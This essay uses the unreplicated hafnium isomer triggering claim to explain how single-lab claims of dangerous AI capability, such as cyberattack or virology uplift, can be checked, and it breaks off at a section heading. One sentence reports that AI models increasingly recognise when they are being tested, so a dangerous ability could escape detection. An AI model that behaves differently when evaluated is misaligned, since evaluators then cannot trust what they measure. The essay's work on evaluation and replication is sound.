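# Unreplicated claims of dangerous capability: the hafnium isomer case and the evaluation of AI

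## What it means to confirm a claim of dangerous capability

In January 1999 a group led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had released some of the energy stored in a long-lived form of the metal hafnium. Collins later told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with the material would hold as much energy as ten tons of explosive, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). The prospect attracted officials who wanted a new kind of weapon or a compact power source, and alarmed others because such a weapon seemed to fall outside existing nonproliferation treaties. Physicists at three US national laboratories looked for the effect with a far stronger X-ray source and found nothing, and no independent group has published a confirmation. In 2003 a report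 from one of those laboratories, *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, conceded that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the effect was real.

AI companies now put outsiders in a similar position when they test their own models, conclude that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or work with a dangerous virus, and announce the result before anyone else has repeated the test. Such an announcement is a single-lab report, meaning that one group has obtained the result and no other group has yet confirmed it. What would count as confirmation depends on exactly what the developer claimed and which checks other people can make.

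### Nuclear isomers and triggering

An atomic nucleus with extra energy typically sheds it in a picosecond, a trillionth of a second (Walker and Carroll, 2005, *Ups and Downs of Nuclear Isomers*). A nuclear isomer is a nucleus that stays in its high-energy state for an unusually long time. Doctors routinely inject one, technetium-99m, to take images of bones, hearts and other organs. Its half-life is six hours, meaning that half of any sample decays in that time. The hafnium isomer, hafnium-178m2, has a half-life of 31 years and stores about 17 times as much energy per nucleus as technetium-99m.

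The delay comes from spin. A nucleus that drops to a lower state has to shed angular momentum (the quantity that measures rotation) as well as energy, and a single gamma ray very rarely carries off a large amount of angular momentum. Hafnium-178m2 has 16 units of spin and the stable nucleus has none, so the isomer releases its large store of energy slowly.

Triggering means making an isomer release its stored energy early. According to the Texas group, an X-ray lifts the nucleus into a nearby state from which it can decay quickly. The X-ray would supply about 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV, an energy unit used for single particles), and the nucleus would release about 2,450 keV, or 245 times as much. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) repeats some estimates that one gram of the pure isomer would release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT if its decay could be sped up.

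Nobody disputes that triggering is possible in principle. Physicists have demonstrated it in an isomer of tantalum, but the incoming photon carries 2,800 keV and the isomer stores only about 75 keV, so triggering uses far more energy than it releases. The Texas report's disputed claim was that such a weak X-ray could trigger the hafnium isomer.

### How evaluators test an AI model

A dangerous capability is something a technology can do that would let a user, or the system itself, cause severe harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, reserves the term for a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model that explains chemistry well makes little difference to a poisoner who already has a textbook with the same information.

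Evaluators test a model to judge whether it has such a capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects, which include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unsupervised action. In the simplest test, an evaluator gives the model a task with a known solution, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, sets the tools and time it can use, and scores the outcome. A standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. A third approach is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than without it.

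Developers run many of these tests themselves. Outside evaluators run others, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, though they usually have less time and less access to the model. The methods are new, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is still unsettled how to keep capability assessments valid and reproducible while models keep changing.

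Results also depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. This can mean better instructions, software tools, repeated attempts, extra training, or using a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation moved results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. Without knowing how the tester elicited a low score, a reader cannot tell whether it reflects the model or the set-up.

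A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task fairly can do the task, whereas a failure shows only that this tester, with these tools, did not get it to succeed. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In physics, too, the weight of a null result, a test that finds no sign of the claimed effect, depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it would have detected a real effect. But physicists can often calculate sensitivity from the strength of the beam and the size of the sample, while evaluators of AI have no comparable formula for elicitation.

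### Four ways to check a result

The easiest check is to re-analyse the first group's data. Zimmerman, in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, recalls doing this informally with the 1999 paper, shortly before he became chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He found that the X-rays seemed to weaken almost as many gamma-ray signals as they seemed to strengthen, and the difference between beam on and beam off looked to him mostly like noise. Re-analysis can expose bad arithmetic or wishful interpretation, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault in the apparatus, because the fault has already affected the data.

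Rerunning the same test produces fresh data. Because AI models can answer the same question differently each time, a rerun reveals results that were lucky or selectively reported. An outsider needs the same model to do this, and developers replace models quickly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators should keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it.

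Testing a claim by another method can expose errors that repeating the original test would reproduce. Scales with a bent spring give the same wrong weight every time, but weighing yourself on the scales at the doctor's surgery can reveal the error. AI evaluation has many sources of repeatable error. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that benchmark scores mix the skill in question with accidents of the test environment: a model can do well by exploiting the test, or badly because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill. The alternative it describes uses few tasks, lets a person help the model past irrelevant obstacles, and relies on closely reading the record of the model's work.

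A more recent dispute about isomers shows how much a change of method can matter. In 2018 a team reported that about one in a hundred nuclei of the isomer molybdenum-93m lost their stored energy as a beam of them slowed down in a solid. The team attributed the loss to an exotic process in which the nucleus absorbs energy from a captured electron. Other physicists later investigated with an independent experiment that had much less background radiation. *Advances in laser-assisted nuclear decay and nuclear excitation* (2026), a review of the field, now attributes most of the loss to collisions between nuclei. Repeating the 2018 experiment exactly might well have produced the same loss without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

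Some claims of dangerous capability come with a product that others can test. If an AI model has written a program that breaks into a test computer, another programmer can run the program and need not trust the original record. The hafnium experiment produced nothing that could be tested in this way. The evidence was a rise of a few per cent in a detector's counts, and once the run was over, a sceptic could examine only the record.

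Replication means a new test of the same claim by an independent group that collects its own data. The group can rerun the original test or use another method. Re-analyzing existing data does not count, and neither does a developer repeating its own test. Inspecting a product of the claimed capability, even a single working key, is not replication either, but it can settle a matter that replication would leave open for years.

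### False alarms and missed dangers

An evaluator can accept a danger that is absent or overstated (a false positive) or miss a danger that is there (a false negative). Charnock and colleagues argue that better access for outsiders would reduce both errors.

The two mistakes harm different people. Taxpayers bore the direct cost of the hafnium programme, which also put arms control under strain. Zimmerman recounts that supporters of the weapon argued it would not count as nuclear, because it involved neither fission nor fusion, so the United States could test it despite the test-ban treaties. Government lawyers called that nonsense. A false alarm about an AI model takes up the developer's time and reduces its sales. It also deprives customers of a useful tool, including those who would have used it for defence, and makes the next warning easier to ignore.

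The harm from a missed danger falls mainly on the eventual victims, who had no part in the decision. The developer bears some of it, through lawsuits and lost reputation, but probably only a small share if the harm is severe. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore lean towards missing dangers. But it also has some incentive to report them, because a reputation for building formidable models can help it sell them. In the hafnium case, the incentive clearly favoured raising the alarm, because the argument for funding the work depended on the effect being real.

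Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although none had shown that the danger was real. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

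### Whether an effect exists, matters and can do harm

People often conflate three claims: that an effect exists, that it is large enough to matter, and that someone could use it to do harm. Zimmerman separated them when he commissioned a review of hafnium from JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government. He asked whether the Texas group had demonstrated faster decay. He asked separately whether anyone was likely to produce the isomer in useful quantities within 20 years, and whether anyone could make large numbers of nuclei release their energy almost simultaneously. By his account, JASON answered no to all three questions.

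The hafnium claim failed because no independent attempt that reached publication found the effect. Critics also asked how much energy the effect would return if it were real. One later experiment by the Texas group suggested that about one in 600 of the X-rays absorbed in a particular way by the atom's electrons would trigger a decay. Six hundred X-rays of roughly 10 keV carry 6,000 keV, already more than twice the 2,450 keV that a decay releases. William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the Pentagon's own hafnium panel, assumed a target in which half the hafnium was in isomer form and calculated that each decay would take 16,000 keV of X-rays, as Physics Today reports. Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, started from the strength claimed in 1999 and similarly found that at best about a tenth of the X-ray energy would be recovered. After counting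 the electricity needed to make the X-rays, he put the return at around one part in 100,000.

A bomb could get around this arithmetic only through a chain reaction, in which each decay sets off others without more X-rays from outside. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because the gamma rays would lose too much of their energy to electrons. JASON added that even if a chain reaction started, the material would fly apart before much of it had decayed. None of these objections depended on whether the 1999 measurement was sound, so if they were right, an official could have turned down a hafnium weapon without settling that question.

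Confirming a dangerous AI capability requires more than showing that it exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding that leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. That finding establishes an ability, but not how much it adds to what a determined person could already do with a search engine and a library, or whether that person could then carry out the protocol. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds the same gap in red-teaming, where exercises typically end once the model has produced harmful content and reports rarely include a comparison with people using ordinary tools.

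The gap between a test result and actual harm varies by field. CSIS points out that a model can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it, and can help design an experiment without supplying the materials. A cyberattack, by contrast, can take place entirely on computers. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has done most of what a real attack requires, so confirming that result provides strong evidence of the danger. After an equally well-confirmed result in biology, someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

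## The hafnium experiments and the attempts to repeat them

The argument over hafnium was mostly about whether the effect existed. For several years the Texas group kept reporting it while other physicists failed to find it, and the two sides disagreed about what those failures proved. Enough of the measurements are public for a reader to check the most important comparison with a short calculation.

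### The 1999 experiment

Collins and twelve co-authors announced the effect in *Accelerated Emission of Gamma Rays from the 31-yr Isomer of 178Hf* (1999). Their sample held 6.3 × 10¹⁴ nuclei of the isomer, about a fifth of a microgram, in a sealed plastic container. They aimed X-rays from a dental unit at it and counted the gamma rays with a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each ray.

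A hafnium isomer decays through a series of levels and gives off a gamma ray at most of the steps. Each step has its own energy, so the detector's record shows sharp peaks, called lines. If the X-rays were making nuclei decay early, some lines should have been stronger with the beam on than off. The group reported that selected lines were about 4% stronger.

The clearest rise was in the line at 495 keV, which gained 6.3% with an uncertainty of 2.2 percentage points. Repeat runs tended to give lower figures, and the group settled on 4%, give or take 2 percentage points. Another line, at 426 keV, gained 2.0% with an uncertainty of 1.3 points. All these increases were below three standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and particle physicists customarily want five before they announce a discovery. Collecting more data was hard because the dental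 unit delivered its X-rays in short pulses. Running it for 24 hours gave only 546 seconds of exposure and used up at least a tenth of its expected life.

Comparing the data with and without the beam also took some judgement. The group scaled the beam-off data so that no hafnium line seemed to weaken significantly under the beam, and no line from a contaminant that X-rays should not affect seemed to strengthen. The adjustment was 0.75%, which is small compared with a rise of 6.3% but less so compared with one of 2.0%. A neighbouring line at 574 keV did not rise at all, although in natural decay that step leads into the one at 495 keV. The group took this as a sign that triggered nuclei joined the decay series lower down, but one would also expect it if the rise at 495 keV was a fluctuation.

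The group calculated how readily a nucleus must absorb X-rays to produce the 4% rise. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to an incoming X-ray. Because a nucleus absorbs X-rays only in a very narrow band of energies, they add up the cross-section across the band to get an integrated cross-section, in square centimetres times keV. Multiplying it by the number of X-rays that cross each square centimetre per second, per keV of energy, gives the chance per second that a nucleus will absorb one. The Texas group's value was 10⁻²¹ cm² keV. The dental unit produced a broad range of X-ray energies, so the experiment could not show which of them triggered the nuclei. The group estimated 40 keV, give or take 20.

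### The theoretical objection

The journal soon received three comments criticizing the size of this number. The strongest absorption seen in nuclei of similar mass would correspond to roughly 10⁻²⁸ cm² keV, according to *Search for X-Ray Induced Acceleration of the Decay of the 31-Yr Isomer* (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, 2001). The Texas value was ten million times larger, though Physics Today puts the gap at a factor of about a million. The comments still left open a small chance that the atom's electrons were somehow helping X-rays reach the nucleus.

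Predictions had disagreed before the experiment. One, scaled up from the known triggering of tantalum, allowed a cross-section as large as 10⁻²¹. A more conventional calculation in 1998 implied that speeding up the isomer's decay by 1% would take nearly four trillion watts of X-rays per square centimetre, while the dental unit had supplied nine thousandths of a watt.

The Texas group could reasonably answer the theorists by pointing to the tantalum work, which Collins had helped to pioneer in the 1980s. That work had also met the objection that the effect was stronger than known nuclear behaviour allowed, but later results eased the concern. James Carroll, a co-author of the 1999 paper who went on to test its claim, recounts this history in *Accelerated Studies of Triggered Gamma Emission from Nuclear Isomers*, a 2005 report for Youngstown State University. He concluded that further experiments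 might well resolve the contradiction over hafnium.

Hafnium does have a known transition at about 127 keV that should trigger the isomer, though only with much more energetic X-rays and very rarely. *Isomer triggering via nuclear excitation by electron capture* (2007) calculates the rate for a related process, in which the nucleus gains energy as its atom captures an electron. In a beam of a million hafnium ions, this process would trigger one nucleus about every 77 days. *Nuclear structure of 178Hf related to the spin-16, 31-year isomer* suggests that at lower energies one X-ray might not be enough, and that the nucleus might have to climb through several intermediate levels.

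The JASON panel read the Texas paper and heard from two of its authors. According to the words quoted in Physics Today, the panel considered the result implausible in advance and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It recommended a definitive test at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Zimmerman remembers the panel's answer as a plain dismissal, but the quoted words are more careful.

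### The first Argonne test

Physicists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories took up the suggestion at the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's synchrotron. As it decays, the hafnium isomer normally passes through a second isomer with a half-life of four seconds, and the Texas group believed that triggered nuclei did so too. The Argonne team therefore kept the beam on the sample for 11 seconds, shut it off, and counted gamma rays for the next 22. About 85% of any nuclei in the four-second state would decay in the first half of that period, so triggering would produce a higher count in the first 11 seconds than in the second. Because the beam was off during counting, no X-rays scattered into the detectors, as they had in the Texas group's 1999 experiment.

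The expected size of the difference follows from a ratio. Left alone, a sample of N nuclei with a mean lifetime τ undergoes N/τ decays per second. Now suppose that a beam delivers φ X-rays per second, per keV, onto an area A. If σ is the integrated cross-section, each nucleus has a chance φσ/A per second of absorbing an X-ray and decaying early, which adds Nφσ/A decays per second. Dividing the extra decays by the natural ones gives the enhancement:

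enhancement = (τ / A) × φ × σ

The number of nuclei cancels, so a large sample and a small one should show the same percentage rise. For this isomer τ is about 45 years, the half-life of 31 years divided by 0.69. The other figures come from Ahmad and colleagues.

| | Texas, 1999 | Argonne, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime (τ) | 1.4 × 10⁹ s | 1.4 × 10⁹ s |
| Area under the beam (A) | 0.8 cm² | 0.03 cm² |
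| X-rays per second per keV (φ) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Texas cross-section (σ) | 10⁻²¹ cm² keV | 10⁻²¹ cm² keV |
| Predicted enhancement | about 0.04 | about 20,000 |
| Observed enhancement | about 0.04 | none, to within 0.02 |

The Texas group calculated its cross-section from the 4% rise, so the agreement in the Texas column is not evidence that the cross-section is right. The Argonne column uses that cross-section to predict the result of a separate experiment. The synchrotron supplied 25,000 times as many X-rays at the relevant energies and concentrated them on a spot about 27 times smaller. If the Texas cross-section was right, there should have been 20,000 extra decays for every natural one. In a steady beam of that strength, the isomer's mean lifetime would have fallen from 45 years to less than a day.

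The team used three samples and two beam settings, and each time saw no change in any line, to within 2%. From this it set an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁷ cm² keV on the cross-section for X-rays between 20 and 60 keV, 500,000 times below the 1999 value. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's press release *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001) said that the results "strongly contradict" the Texas reports.

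The conclusion does not depend on the exact Texas figure. Other papers from the group gave lower cross-sections. The lowest was around 2 × 10⁻²³, on the assumption that the right energy coincided with a spike in the dental unit's output. Even with that value, the expected enhancement at Argonne is more than 400.

A faulty set-up could also have produced a null result, for example if the beam had missed the sample. The team guarded against this by monitoring the X-rays that hafnium atoms give off when a beam strikes them. Triggered nuclei might also have skipped the four-second state and decayed while the beam was on. The team looked for such decays and found none, although background radiation made the limit on them about ten times weaker.

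### The dispute over low-energy X-rays

Collins replied that the Argonne team had looked at the wrong energies. His group had used filters to block some of the X-rays in its beam and concluded that the triggering happened below 20 keV. It published this result in *γ emission from the 31-yr isomer of 178Hf induced by x-ray irradiation* (2000), before the Argonne experiment began. Argonne had mixed its hafnium with aluminium powder and sealed it behind an aluminium window. Aluminium absorbs low-energy X-rays, so in Collins's view it had shielded the hafnium from the only X-rays that could trigger the isomer.

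The 2000 experiment found a rise of 1.6% in the 213 keV line, with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. That is more than five standard deviations, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But an error bar of this kind usually reflects random variation in the counts, and would not reveal a detector that behaved slightly differently whenever the X-rays were on. The rise also appeared in different lines from those of 1999. The group had a reason for this difference, since a lead filter had prevented it from measuring the 213 keV line properly the first time.

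Collins's objection to the aluminium was partly valid, though less so than he claimed. The 2001 Argonne paper had already given limits at low energies, including 10⁻²⁶ cm² keV at 10 keV. The Texas group's revised cross-section was at least 2.2 × 10⁻²² cm² keV, which is 22,000 times higher. The beam was so intense that many X-rays got through the aluminium. However, the Argonne team had to make large corrections for those that did not, and a mistake in those corrections would have weakened the limit.

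The team removed this source of doubt by repeating the experiment with a thin layer of hafnium plated onto disks of beryllium, a metal that lets low-energy X-rays through. It also tested the beam with a thin copper target. Copper emits its own X-rays when a beam hits it, and beam X-rays below 10 keV should have caused half of this emission, and all those below 20 keV 86% of it. The measured emission matched the calculation to within a factor of two, so the low-energy X-rays were evidently reaching the target.

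Again there was no sign of faster decay. Ahmad, Banar and colleagues (2003), in *Search for x-ray induced decay of the 31-yr isomer of 178Hf*, set a limit of 10⁻²⁶ cm² keV for energies between 6 and 20 keV, and looser limits down to 4 keV. The limit at 10 keV was about the same as before, but it no longer depended on large corrections.

Collins then objected that the new target contained too little of the isomer. Judging by its radioactivity, it held about 1.8 × 10¹³ nuclei, a fortieth of the smallest sample in the first test. But the formula for the enhancement does not depend on the number of nuclei. A smaller sample gives fewer gamma rays and therefore larger chance fluctuations, which the team had already allowed for by calculating the limit at 99% confidence. It then doubled the limit to cover uncertainties in the apparatus. To defend the claim, Collins would have needed to show that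 this calculation was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Physics Today reports that he instead called the work the team's "second published failure", and attributed the failures sometimes to incompetence and sometimes to intent.

### SPring-8 and the search for a mechanism

By then the Texas group had moved to SPring-8, a synchrotron in Japan. Unlike the Argonne team, it used a monochromator, which selects X-rays of almost a single energy. This gives up most of the intensity but lets the experimenter tune the beam and see at which energy an effect appears. In 2002 the group reported an excess of four standard deviations just above 9.56 keV.

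That is the energy at which an X-ray can knock an electron out of hafnium's L shell, the second layer of electrons from the nucleus. Another electron then drops into the gap and sheds energy, normally by giving off an X-ray or ejecting a further electron. Very occasionally, the nucleus absorbs the energy instead, if it has a transition of almost exactly the right energy. Physicists call this nuclear excitation by electronic transition, or NEET. It offered a way round the theorists' objection, because atoms absorb X-rays far more readily than nuclei do.

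For NEET to explain the new data, it would have had to follow about one in 600 of these ionizations. Researchers had conclusively observed it only in gold, where it follows about one in 20 million. Evgenii Tkalya, a theorist at Moscow State University, calculated that the process in hafnium was many orders of magnitude too weak. Michael Harston, working with Carroll at Youngstown State University, reached the same conclusion separately. He calculated a probability below one in 100 million for any transition up to 80 keV above the isomer, using a method that had correctly reproduced the measurement in gold.

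These calculations rule out one explanation for the effect, which could in principle have had another cause. But unless the electrons contributed, the Texas group's results again required a nucleus to absorb X-rays millions of times more readily than any comparable nucleus does.

A four-standard-deviation result sounds much stronger than those of 1999, but how much stronger it is depends on how many places the group had looked. Suppose a team examines ten gamma-ray lines at twenty X-ray energies, giving it 200 chances to find an excess. With no real effect, it would still see an excess of three standard deviations somewhere about one time in four, but an excess of four less than one time in a hundred. So luck is not a very good explanation for the SPring-8 result either, and a sceptic has to suspect the apparatus or the analysis. When Collins later showed a more pronounced excess at about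 the same energy, Richard Garwin, a physicist on the JASON panel, asked how he had chosen the baseline for measuring it. Garwin also wanted to see the data on either side of the narrow range that Collins had plotted.

### Tests by former co-authors

Some of the most telling null results came from people who had helped to make the original claim. Carroll and Hill Roberts, of the contractor SRS Technologies, had both co-written the 1999 paper. In September 2001 they searched for the triggering energy at another synchrotron, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and saw no effect. They covered the energies at which X-rays can eject L-shell electrons from hafnium, and a further range from 12 to 13 keV. Roberts, in *Novel Techniques for the Production of Gamma Rays*, gives the smallest effect they could have detected as 10⁻²⁵ cm² keV, about 2,000 times below the Texas group's value from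 the year before.

In June 2003 Carroll's team went to SPring-8 to repeat the 2002 experiment itself. The team now included a third author of the 1999 paper, S. A. Karamian of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Russia. They moved the X-ray energy in small steps across the range in which Collins had reported the largest effect, and counted for about ten minutes at each step, compared with Collins's 50 seconds. They also used a better detector, and Carroll estimated that his measurements were at least 4.5 times as precise as Collins's.

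As a control, the team also measured with the beam on the hafnium, then shifted the target slightly so that the beam passed through the bare beryllium beside it. Scattered X-rays could disturb the detector in both positions, but the beam could trigger decays only when it was on the hafnium. This is a good way to catch instrumental errors that could produce a small, steady, false rise.

The gamma-ray counts showed only random variation, with no rise at the energy where Collins had found one. On average they were 0.5% lower with the beam on the hafnium than with it off, whereas triggering would have raised them. Carroll attributed the difference to a slight change in the target's position. Longer measurements at 9.567 keV, supposedly the best energy for triggering, matched those at 9 keV, where the L-shell mechanism could not operate. A further experiment at SPring-8 in 2004 also recorded only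 natural decay.

This test was less sensitive than Argonne's because the beam was much weaker and covered only 42% of the hafnium, which would have diluted any rise. But it addressed an objection that Argonne's test could not, because it used the Texas group's own method at the same synchrotron. Carroll also had little to gain from a null result, since he had co-authored the original paper and was running a research programme on triggering. He reported in 2005 that Collins's group had continued to publish positive results and every other group had reported null ones.

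### TRIP and the Livermore assessment

One later experiment may be an exception. The Pentagon's hafnium programme planned a test called TRIP (Triggered Isomer Proof), which apparently took place at Brookhaven. Supporters say it confirmed triggering, and that a report on the result circulated in 2008 for official use only. Zimmerman quotes a 2006 letter in which Ehsan Khan, one of the programme's managers, wrote that TRIP had been so successful that an independent board had recommended further research.

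Nobody has published the data, so other physicists cannot check the samples, the controls or the statistics. This does not show that the test failed, since officials might withhold a positive result because of its military value as readily as they might withhold an embarrassing one. But what is known about the design is not encouraging. The organisers had invited critics to comment on the plans, on the understanding that the critics would accept a positive result if the experimenters followed their suggestions. Zimmerman proposed taking measurements with the target removed and with ordinary hafnium in its place, and having a computer control the runs so that the experimenters could not adjust their instruments to favour the isomer. The organisers rejected all of these proposals.

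It is also doubtful that TRIP was independent enough to count as a replication. Zimmerman identifies its leader as Pat McDaniel, and a P. McDaniel is listed as a co-author of the 1999 paper. Carroll was also a co-author, but his later results went against the paper's claim. A positive result from another co-author would carry less weight, particularly without the controls Zimmerman had suggested.

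In October 2008 a Livermore team led by Edward Hartouni completed a long assessment of the physics, report LLNL-TR-407631. Secondary accounts quote it as finding the Texas results statistically marginal and inconsistent, with no confirmation from any independent group. Hartouni's public paper based on the report says more briefly that later experiments failed to verify the 1999 result. It compares only two values for the strength of the effect, the 1999 Texas value and the 2001 Argonne limit, and does not mention TRIP. Hartouni was in contact with both sides, and he thanks Collins and John Schiffer of the Argonne team for their communications. But Livermore was also one of the three laboratories behind the Argonne tests, so its assessment was not neutral, and it added mainly calculations rather than new evidence about X-ray triggering.

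Some physicists have continued to treat the question as open. Hsu, Talbert and Ward (2017), in *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction*, wrote that a decade of experiments had ended "without any solid conclusions". *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019) is more critical, noting that different gamma-ray lines increased in different Texas measurements, that other groups did not see the effect, and that the results contradicted theory by orders of magnitude. But it also notes that theorists had analysed only the isomer's usual decay by gamma rays, and suggests studying whether X-rays could speed up the rarer decays that turn the nucleus into another element. Such a calculation might be worthwhile, but it would not explain why experiments at Argonne did not find the extra gamma rays that Collins reported.

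### How much the null results rule out

One of the null results on hafnium was very weak. In 2002 Roberts left a sample in an intense beam at Brookhaven for 97 hours, then checked whether it had lost more of the isomer than natural decay would explain. Only about 0.025% of the nuclei decay naturally in that time, so if the beam had sped up the decay by 10%, it would have removed a further 0.0025%. But instrument problems shifted the comparison with an unirradiated sample by 0.1% between the start and end of the experiment, which is 40 times that extra loss. Roberts wrote that the experiment could not detect an effect of this kind, so he could not rule one out.

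The Argonne experiments were different because the team could work out beforehand what the Texas claim implied. An effect of the claimed size would have made the decay rate thousands of times higher, and chance could not plausibly have hidden such an increase. Only a fault in the apparatus could have done so. The checks on the beam made a fault unlikely, as did the second target, which would have had to fail in the same way.

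No experiment of this kind can show that the effect is exactly zero. X-rays might still trigger the isomer at a rate below the Argonne limit, and ordinary nuclear physics allows an integrated cross-section of around 10⁻²⁸ cm² keV. But that would be a different discovery from the one Collins announced, and it would be useless as a source of energy. Hartouni calculated that, with a cross-section at the 2001 Argonne limit, the isomer would return at most about a millionth of the energy in the X-rays, before counting the energy needed to produce them.

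It was harder to pin down what the claim was. The Texas group's account of which X-rays worked changed several times.

| Texas claim | X-ray energy | Reported effect | Outcome of other groups' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 20–60 keV | About 4%, in selected lines | Argonne limit 500,000 times lower |
| 2000 | Below 20 keV | 1.6%, in the 213 keV line | Argonne limit about 20,000 times lower |
| 2002 | Just above 9.56 keV | 1–3%, within narrow energy bands | Argonne limit at least 1,000 times lower; Carroll found no rise |
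| Later | About 11 keV | A new nuclear level that would allow triggering | No other group confirmed the level |

Some of this is normal, since an experimenter who starts with a dental X-ray unit has only a rough idea of the energy involved, and better equipment ought to narrow it down. It would be unfair to hold Collins to 40 keV. But each revision meant that critics had tested something the group no longer claimed. The expected size of the effect also changed. Roberts designed some of his 2002 measurements to detect rises of more than 10%, because reports from the Texas group had led him to expect them. He later realised that he should have been looking for a rise of a few per cent, which was too small for his data to show.

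The Argonne team's broad beam guarded well against this because it covered the whole range at once. A monochromatic beam tests one narrow band at a time, so supporters can always move the claim to the next band. Together, the two Argonne experiments gave limits from 6 to 100 keV that were well below every positive result. Supporters of the Texas group have objected that the beam was not monochromatic, but neither were the dental unit's X-rays. This should not matter, because the enhancement depends on the number of X-rays per keV at the energy the nucleus absorbs, regardless of how many X-rays there are at other energies.

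The Texas group also reported a new gamma-ray line, near 130 keV, that nobody had seen in the isomer's natural decay, so the Argonne team had to go back to its data and look for it. In 2005 the team published a final analysis, *Search for X-Ray Induced Decay of the 31-y Isomer of 178Hf*, which Ahmad, Gemmell and colleagues describe as necessary because of the successive reports of lower energies and new lines. They found no new line, with a limit more than 100 times below the reported level. Following the claim this far had taken three papers over four years. The Texas group could have spared its critics much of that work by stating before each test which energy, which lines and how large a rise it expected, and what result would persuade it that the effect was not there.

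## How the US government acted on the hafnium claim

By the time the Argonne team published its final analysis in 2005, the Pentagon had started a programme to exploit the hafnium effect and Congress had moved to end it. The programme was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. Researchers had already tried to confirm the claim when DARPA backed it, but it remained unconfirmed.

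| Date | Evidence and advice | Programme and funding |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | The Texas group publishes its first result | |
| July 1999 | JASON finds the result implausible and recommends a synchrotron test | |
| August 2001 | The Argonne team publishes its first null result | |
| September 2002 | The Institute for Defense Analyses faults the 1999 paper | |
| End of 2002 | | DARPA sets up a panel on producing the isomer |
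| May 2003 | | The panel hears Collins but nobody from Argonne |
| August 2003 | Five panel members and ten other experts ask for an independent review | |
| Early 2004 | | DARPA cuts its two-year budget of $30 million by half or more |
| Mid-2004 | | Both armed services committees refuse to authorise funding |

Accounts differ on when DARPA began. Zimmerman, writing from memory, says 2001. Physics Today, which covered the dispute as it happened, dates the production panel to the end of 2002. *Scary Things Come in Small Packages*, Weinberger's (2004) article for the Washington Post's magazine, puts it in early 2003. The later dates are more likely, because Martin Stickley, the official who ran the programme, joined DARPA only in 2002. The panel therefore began work more than a year after physicists had published a strong replication attempt that found nothing, which DARPA disregarded.

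### What the reviewers advised

The Air Force was already supporting Collins's work in 1999, when Zimmerman, who worked on arms control at the State Department, asked JASON for its opinion. Pat McDaniel, an Air Force researcher and co-author of the original paper, had found an ally at Sandia National Laboratories, and supporters were handing out buttons that read "I believe in isomers". Colleagues at the State Department asked Zimmerman why a Pentagon research project was any of their business, and he could offer JASON only a token payment.

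Supporters could fairly criticise JASON's review because it lasted a single day, according to Weinberger, and Collins never spoke to the panel, although two of his co-authors did. The review's most useful result was probably the Argonne test, which John Becker of Livermore organised partly because people in industry kept asking him about hafnium.

In 2002 the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for science and technology turned to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the Defense Department funds, for a second review, which was more thorough than the first. The institute's staff went through hundreds of papers, including Collins's, and concluded that his 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". They thought basic research on isomers should continue, but warned against pushing it towards practical uses before the groundwork was done.

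George Ullrich, a senior Pentagon official in charge of weapons research, accepted this advice, and his office decided to leave the subject to universities. A few months later DARPA, also part of the Pentagon, set up its production panel. Stickley did not answer Weinberger's questions, so it is unclear how he weighed the review. McDaniel told her that Stickley's interest began during an earlier job in London, where he had managed Air Force research and supported some of Collins's Eastern European colleagues.

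### The production panel and the letter

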